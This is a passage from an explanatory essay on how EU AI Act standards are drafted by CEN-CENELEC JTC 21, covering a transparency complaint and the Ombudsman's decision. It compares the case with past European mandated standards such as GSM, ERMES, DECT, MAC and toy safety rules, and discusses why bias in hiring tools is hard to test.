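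The Commission's argument about drafts is legally coherent, but it means people can read a rule once it applies and still can't find out who argued for its weakest clause. The public enquiry only partly makes up for this, because it shows them the text and not the discussion behind it. Some privacy is reasonable, since experts may speak more freely, or admit a fault in their own company's product, if nobody will quote them, but publishing a list of their employers would not stop them from speaking freely.

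The campaigners wanted conflict-of-interest rules like those for the expert groups that advise the Commission, whose members must declare that they have no such conflict. The Commission replied that this would exclude companies that provide AI systems and deprive JTC 21 of expertise it needs, but it did not claim that these companies were disinterested.

On 30 April 2026 the European Ombudsman asked for a meeting, partly to find out whether the Commission had legal means to require more transparency. The decision came on 25 November. *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) reports no maladministration. The Ombudsman found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, that it reviews the content of standards meaningfully before approving them, and that it is working to involve civil society more.

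The European Ombudsman, Anjinho, found no maladministration but encouraged the Commission to use the means at its disposal to get more openness from the standards bodies, and made a series of suggestions. The Ombudsman announced this on 27 November as a request to enhance transparency. Both the campaigners and the Commission can cite part of the outcome in their favour. The suggestions are not binding, and the Commission can't simply order private bodies to publish their minutes.

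The Commission has some leverage through its standardisation request, which already requires CEN and CENELEC to report every six months on how they involve small firms and societal groups. If the Commission extends or replaces that request, it could also ask for a published list of affiliations. This would come too late for EN 18286, which was drafted entirely under the old rules and which the Commission cited six weeks before the Ombudsman's decision.

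### Drafters who will be judged by the text

Engineers from GSM operators helped specify equipment their employers would buy, and engineers from Nokia helped specify equipment Nokia would sell. A bad standard would have lost both the operators and Nokia customers. For the AI Act, an engineer from a company that makes hiring tools is helping to decide what an authority may later fault that company for, and a weak standard on bias may not hurt the company at all.

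JTC 21 also has no equivalent of the GSM operators, who could reject a manufacturer and order from another. Consumer and union representatives have the right interest but no vote or purchasing power. The Commission can refuse a draft, but it doesn't bear the consequences of the standard as an operator did.

Many of JTC 21's members don't fit this description. The inspection company DEKRA had two representatives in the campaigners' count, and the consultancies Deloitte and EY each had several. Firms like these sell testing, certification or advice, so a demanding standard can bring them business whether or not it protects people. For example, a requirement for long records of every decision about bias would create plenty of paid work, but a simple test on a large number of CVs might catch more discrimination. EY has also assessed draft standards for the Commission, though it will not assess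 the AI ones.

Companies that already meet strict rules are another exception, since a strict standard may add little to their costs. Some established healthcare and legal technology companies that Kilian and colleagues interviewed thought regulation could increase trust in their market.

The smaller companies also want clarity from a standard. Several told Kilian and colleagues that they did not know what evidence of bias testing an authority would accept. Even a strict standard would help them if it specified that evidence.

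According to Hallensleben, global companies want European standards to be as close as possible to international ones. They want compatibility, much as the GSM manufacturers did, because a company selling in fifty countries would rather follow one set of rules. But when the international text consists mostly of recommendations, adopting it also means accepting a weaker standard, and outsiders can't tell whether a company wants compatibility or weaker rules.

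Private interests also affected GSM, as Alcatel's campaign for its wideband system and Motorola's licences show, but they mostly harmed rival companies, which had engineers and lawyers and usually helped write the standard. A weak AI standard on bias would instead harm rejected applicants, most of whom have never heard of JTC 21.

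## How other mandated European standards turned out

ERMES, a European standard for pagers, had industry support and reserved spectrum, as GSM did, but failed within about ten years. GSM may therefore be unusual, and its success may owe less to the single standard than people assume.

### One system in Europe, several in the United States

American regulators approved a single analogue system in the early 1980s but let operators choose among several digital systems in the 1990s. If a common standard matters a lot, mobile phones should have spread faster in countries that had one.

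Gruber and Verboven (2001), in *The evolution of markets under entry and standards regulation*, tested this with yearly data on 140 countries from 1981 to 1997. They assumed that phones spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as fewer people were left to buy one, and estimated how events such as the arrival of a second operator changed the speed.

Thirteen of the 118 countries with analogue networks had competing systems. In the more detailed versions of the model, having competing systems slowed annual growth by about 6 or 7 percentage points. The effect was about 4 points in the simpler versions, and it disappeared in one that allowed some of the difference in countries' starting levels to persist.

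The estimates for digital systems also suggested slower growth but were too imprecise to rely on. Only eight countries had competing digital systems, and they supplied about 15 of the 1,050 yearly observations. Competition between digital operators had a much clearer effect, raising growth by 12 to 18 points in the main versions.

Koski and Kretschmer (2005), in *Entry, Standards and Competition*, studied the spread of digital phones and the price of calls in industrialised countries from 1991 to 2000. They found that countries with a single standard launched digital service earlier and that phones then spread faster, but that calls cost more. Their explanation is that operators with incompatible networks cut prices to sign up customers first, because a customer who joins a rival must buy a new phone to switch and is therefore hard to win back.

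The finding on how fast phones spread depends on a statistical correction. Data on digital phone use exist only for countries where service has started, and those may have been the most promising markets. Before correcting for this, Koski and Kretschmer found that a single standard had no significant effect on how quickly phone use spread.

The size of the price effect is also hard to believe. Taken literally, the corrected estimate means that a single standard multiplies prices by more than 200,000. This is probably because the model includes a separate term for each country and countries rarely changed their policy on standards, which makes the effect of policy very hard to separate from other differences between countries. Even the direction of the effects on price and speed is therefore uncertain. Nokia, a major maker of GSM equipment, helped fund the study.

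The finding on earlier launches comes from a separate model without those country terms. But America's late start had another cause, the delay in auctioning spectrum. According to Gandal and colleagues, American regulators didn't finish their first auction for the new digital services until March 1995, when every country in Europe already had at least one GSM operator. An American mandate for GSM would not have helped operators that were still waiting for frequencies.

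Gruber (2002), in *Endogenous Sunk Costs in Mobile Telecommunications*, argues that allocating more spectrum also allows more operators to survive in a market. In the United States, Canada and, until 1999, Mexico, mobile users paid to receive calls, which gave them a reason to keep their phones switched off. Koski and Kretschmer found slower growth under this pricing rule, but they couldn't separate its effect from those of other differences between these three countries and the rest.

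### What the American approach produced

CDMA, promoted by the American company Qualcomm, lets many phones use the same frequencies at the same time and uses codes to separate their calls. European operators could not have used it in the spectrum reserved for GSM. American operators were free to try it, and it worked well enough that both main third-generation systems, including Europe's choice, WCDMA, used coding derived from it.

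Gruber and Verboven accept that this may partly offset the disadvantage of having several systems. Their data end in 1997, too early to include any benefit from third-generation networks. Europe may have gained from its own common standard in the 1990s and then, in the following decade, from America's lack of one.

At first the American route also looked faster. CDMA2000, the other third-generation system, was a fairly simple upgrade for existing CDMA networks. Gandal and colleagues report that it had almost 32 million subscribers worldwide by the end of January 2003, compared with 160,000 for WCDMA. WCDMA later overtook it.

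American customers also suffered less from incompatibility than one might expect. By 2003 CDMA, TDMA and GSM each had nearly nationwide coverage, without any regulator requiring it.

### Pagers and cordless phones

The ERMES directive of 1990 closely resembled the GSM directive. It required governments to set aside four radio channels for a pan-European paging service by the end of 1992, and to plan for the service to occupy the whole band as commercial demand grew, according to a recital in the law that later repealed it (EU Monitor's copy).

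Market research had found a clear need for pagers that worked across borders. ETSI wrote the ERMES standard for them, and many countries licensed networks, but too few people subscribed. A survey at the end of 2001 found that most CEPT countries no longer used the band for ERMES. In March 2005, CEPT's Electronic Communications Committee withdrew its decision on the frequencies and concluded that the forecasts had been too optimistic.

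The ECC does not say why demand was so low, but GSM is a likely reason. A GSM phone could receive short messages like a pager, and could also send replies and make calls. The spectrum reserved for ERMES stayed largely idle for years.

DECT, the European standard for digital cordless phones, did much better. A 1991 directive (available on EUR-Lex) required governments to designate the 1880–1900 MHz band for DECT by 1 January 1992 and to give DECT priority over other services in that band. RIPE's *DECT*, a presentation from about 2000, lists 21 million home systems and 1.5 million business systems in Europe. ETSI, which publishes the standard, now calls it the worldwide de facto standard for cordless telephony.

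DECT had a rival, CT2, which CEPT had provisionally recommended in 1987. According to DECT Forum (2016), the industry's own association, the two camps fought for some time, with many national interests at stake. The directive presumably helped DECT by giving it protected frequencies.

DECT also had an easier task than GSM or ERMES. A household could buy a base station and handset together and use them with its existing telephone line. It didn't matter whether the neighbours had DECT, and nobody had to build a national network first. A paging service such as ERMES had to cover a large area before it was much use to a traveller.

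### Satellite television

The 1986 television directive was stricter than any of these. It concerned MAC, a family of analogue television transmission systems that European officials hoped would lead to high-definition broadcasting. *Council Directive 86/529/EEC* (Council of the European Communities, 1986) required governments to ensure that direct satellite broadcasters used only MAC systems, whereas the GSM directive kept other systems out of a frequency band.

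However, the directive applied only to channels between 11.7 and 12.5 GHz, which governments had assigned to powerful broadcasting satellites. Broadcasters on medium-power satellites outside that band could keep using PAL, the older system that most viewers' sets already supported. Tekkiepix's *MAC*, a retrospective account, describes how the satellite operator Astra and Rupert Murdoch's Sky used this loophole while a British competitor was still waiting for MAC chips. In May 1991 a British minister told Parliament that most viewers received satellite television in PAL (Hansard, 1991).

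The governments had also weakened the common standard by choosing different versions of it. Britain chose D-MAC, while France and Germany chose the simpler D2-MAC, and this split made chips more expensive to develop.

A second directive, in 1992, was meant to move all new satellite channels to D2-MAC from 1995, but many broadcasters rejected the plan. In June 1994 only 35 of the 202 satellite services in western Europe used a MAC system, according to Sequentia's *Progress on the definition of norms for digital TV* (1994). By then digital television was so close that a new analogue system looked like a waste of money, and ministers had dropped the obligation.

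The replacement came from an industry group called DVB (Digital Video Broadcasting). Broadcasters, manufacturers, satellite operators and officials signed a memorandum of understanding in September 1993 and built their system on an international standard for compressing video. DVB became the basis of digital television in Europe. DVB resembled the GSM memorandum more than MAC did, because the companies that would use the system had agreed on it.

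### Trying to repeat GSM

The EU used GSM as its model for third-generation mobile phones. In CORDIS's *Europe way ahead in third generation mobile communications*, an official named Da Silva says that Europe went from many standards to one, while the United States went from one to seven.

The EU adopted its decision on third-generation mobile in December 1998 and published it the following month. According to a 2001 Commission document reproduced by Parlementaire Monitor, the decision required governments to have their licensing systems ready by 1 January 2000, so that companies could start service by January 2002 "if they so wished". Writers sometimes exaggerate what it required, as they do with the GSM directive. Gandal and colleagues, for example, say that the EU mandated third-generation services by the end of 2002.

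WCDMA services were late, and no operator in the EU had launched them by the end of 2002. That December, the responsible commissioner, Erkki Liikanen, predicted that a 3G boom was at least five years away (Times Higher Education's *No 3G boom for at least five years, says Liikanen* (2002)). ETSI had approved the standard before any working technology was available, and WCDMA networks needed new equipment.

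Licences were also expensive. The British auction raised €38.5 billion and the German one €50 billion, according to vLex. Operators across Europe took on more than €100 billion of debt, according to Agence Europe's *Commission wants to launch a dialogue for the share-out* (2001). Europe had harmonised the technology, but each government could choose how to sell its spectrum. Member states had opposed common licensing rules, and the Commission blamed part of the trouble on their absence.

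Third-generation networks did eventually spread across Europe, so this was a delay and an expensive one, but not a failure like ERMES.

GSM-R, a smaller attempt to build on GSM, went better than ERMES. Europe's railways had more than 35 different radio systems, and drivers could not always use the same equipment across a border. In 1997, 32 railways signed a memorandum promising to install GSM-R, a version of GSM adapted for trains. Laperrouza (2008), in *Transferring standards*, judges it a success based on interviews with manufacturers, railway operators and regulators. The railways took a technology that already worked and were themselves the buyers, so they avoided much of the risk that had caused ERMES to fail.

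### Magnets in toys and the view from an excavator

All of these were compatibility standards. The AI standards are closer to the harmonised safety standards for toys, machinery and medical devices.

Small, powerful magnets are one danger that a standard can deal with. If a child swallows two of them, they can attract each other through the walls of the bowel and perforate it. In 2008, after a series of injuries and recalls, the Commission required warnings on magnetic toys as a temporary measure. A revision of EN 71-1, the European standard on the mechanical safety of toys, followed in 2009. It requires a loose magnet to be either too big to fit inside a test cylinder about the size of a young child's throat or weaker than a set limit.

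The standard for magnets in toys turned a general duty into a clear test. A laboratory can check a toy in minutes, and two laboratories should get the same result. A toy maker knows what to change, and an authority can remove a toy that fails from the market. Injuries continued, partly because companies sold similar magnets as desk ornaments for adults, which the toy rules didn't cover.

A committee can also get a measurable danger wrong, as a machinery standard shows. EN 474-1 is the general standard for earth-moving machines such as excavators. Germany objected that its clause on the driver's field of view did not protect people near the machine well enough. In January 2015, the Commission cited the standard with a restriction in Implementing Decision (EU) 2015/27, so that following this clause gave no presumption of conformity with the relevant safety requirements.

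Defenders of the AI Act's standards system rely on this kind of control, and here it worked, at least formally. A government noticed the weakness, and the Commission withheld the legal benefit. It helped that accidents on building sites are visible, unlike most of a hiring tool's mistakes.

### The PIP breast implants

The best-known failure of Europe's product safety system resulted mainly from inadequate checking. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel in its approved design. French inspectors discovered this in March 2010, after hundreds of thousands of women had received PIP implants. The implants ruptured more often than other makes, and in 2013 a French court convicted the company's founder of fraud.

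TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had certified PIP's quality system and visited the factory regularly. It announced its visits in advance, so PIP had time to hide the industrial gel. A German patient sued TÜV Rheinland, arguing that an inspector who had looked at the delivery notes and invoices would have noticed the gel.

In *Schmitt* (C-219/15, 2017), the Court of Justice held that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, test devices or examine a manufacturer's business records. They had to act only if there was evidence that a device might not comply. The EU has since required notified bodies to carry out unannounced audits of manufacturers at least once every five years.

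A stricter standard for silicone would not have stopped PIP, because the company was already ignoring the specification it had declared. The case is therefore weak evidence about how well committees write standards, but stronger evidence about quality management, the subject of the first finished AI standard. A company can keep orderly procedures and records while making a dangerous product, and an assessor who looks mainly at the procedures may miss the danger. The Ghent company assesses its own hiring tool, so no outside assessor will check even its procedures.

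### A law that applied before its standards were ready

Harmonised standards for medical devices also came late. The EU adopted a new regulation on the devices in 2017. In 2020 CEN and CENELEC rejected the Commission's first request for standards to support it, then accepted a revised request the following year. The regulation began to apply on 26 May 2021, and the Commission cited the first harmonised standards under it that July.

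The EU can apply a product law without cited standards, as it did with the Medical Device Regulation. It had postponed that regulation by a year, but because of the pandemic rather than a lack of standards. In 2023 it gave older devices more time, mainly because there were too few notified bodies to assess them all.

Medical device manufacturers managed partly because they could work from decades of earlier standards. These no longer gave a presumption of conformity with the new law, but they described accepted practice on subjects such as sterilisation, and both companies and assessors knew them. Makers of hiring tools have no comparable body of European standards, which weakens the medical device case as an argument against postponing the AI rules.

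### Why discrimination is harder to test than a magnet

Engineers can disagree about the permitted strength of a magnet but still agree on how to measure it, whereas there is no agreement on what to measure to assess discrimination.

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for jobs through the Ghent company's tool, and 50 of the men and 30 of the women meet the employer's requirements.

| | Men | Women |
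|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Applicants who meet the requirements | 50 | 30 |
| Shortlisted by a tool that makes no mistakes | 50 | 30 |
| Shortlisted if the total stays at 80 and the rates must be equal | 40 | 40 |

The tool that makes no mistakes treats every qualified person alike, but it shortlists men far more often than women. If the standard requires equal rates, the tool has to reject at least ten qualified men and shortlist at least ten women who don't meet the requirements. Both tests are reasonable measures of fairness, but no tool can pass both in this example.

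More data would not settle the matter, because the requirements may be unfair. If the employer asks for ten years of unbroken experience, fewer women may qualify because they are more likely to have taken time off to raise children. If the company trained its tool on past hiring decisions, "qualified" may partly mean "similar to people earlier recruiters liked".

EU discrimination law doesn't set a numerical threshold either. A practice that puts women at a particular disadvantage can be lawful if the employer shows that it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim, and courts decide this case by case. A standards committee that chose one test and one threshold would settle in advance a question the law leaves to judges.

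This explains why JTC 21 might prefer a procedure to a threshold, and why the subject takes time. Some testing can still be useful. A standard could require the company to report several measures for each group, including shortlisting and error rates. An authority could then see the differences and ask for reasons, even without an agreed pass mark.

Some of the AI standards are also harder to write than others. Logging and cybersecurity are closer to ordinary engineering, and a committee can specify what a system must record without first defining fairness. The toy and machinery standards are a better guide to logging and cybersecurity than to bias.

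### The trouble with a famous precedent

Friesenbichler writes that hopes of repeating GSM's growth by setting another standard "were dashed". People who cite GSM in the debate about AI rarely mention the failed ERMES and MAC standards, perhaps because few of them have heard of either.

GSM is one very famous success, which is weak evidence of how often European mandates for compatibility standards work. If Europe had mandated 50 such standards, GSM would probably be the one people remember whether five or 45 of them had succeeded.

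Adding a few more cases only partly solves this problem. DECT succeeded, ERMES and MAC failed, and third-generation mobile was late and expensive. These cases don't show how often European mandates succeed, because they are not a random sample. They are well documented and instructive, while most requested standards attract too little interest for anyone to write their history.

A few cases can still rule out simple claims. ERMES failed under almost the same kind of directive as GSM, so such a directive is not enough to make a standard succeed. DECT also succeeded, so GSM was not a unique piece of luck. MAC failed despite having the strictest law of the group, so legal force does not reliably make up for a technology that its users don't want.

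The cases also suggest, less firmly, why the results differed. Companies promised to use GSM, GSM-R and DVB, which fits the view that such promises matter. But those companies may have been good at picking technologies that would have succeeded anyway.

For a better estimate, researchers would start from a full list of the standards the Commission has requested over twenty years or so, and choose a measure of success before looking at the results. For a mobile phone standard, the measure could be the number of users. For a toy standard, it could be injuries, compared with those from similar products the standard did not cover. For a standard on bias in hiring, researchers would first have to agree on what to count.
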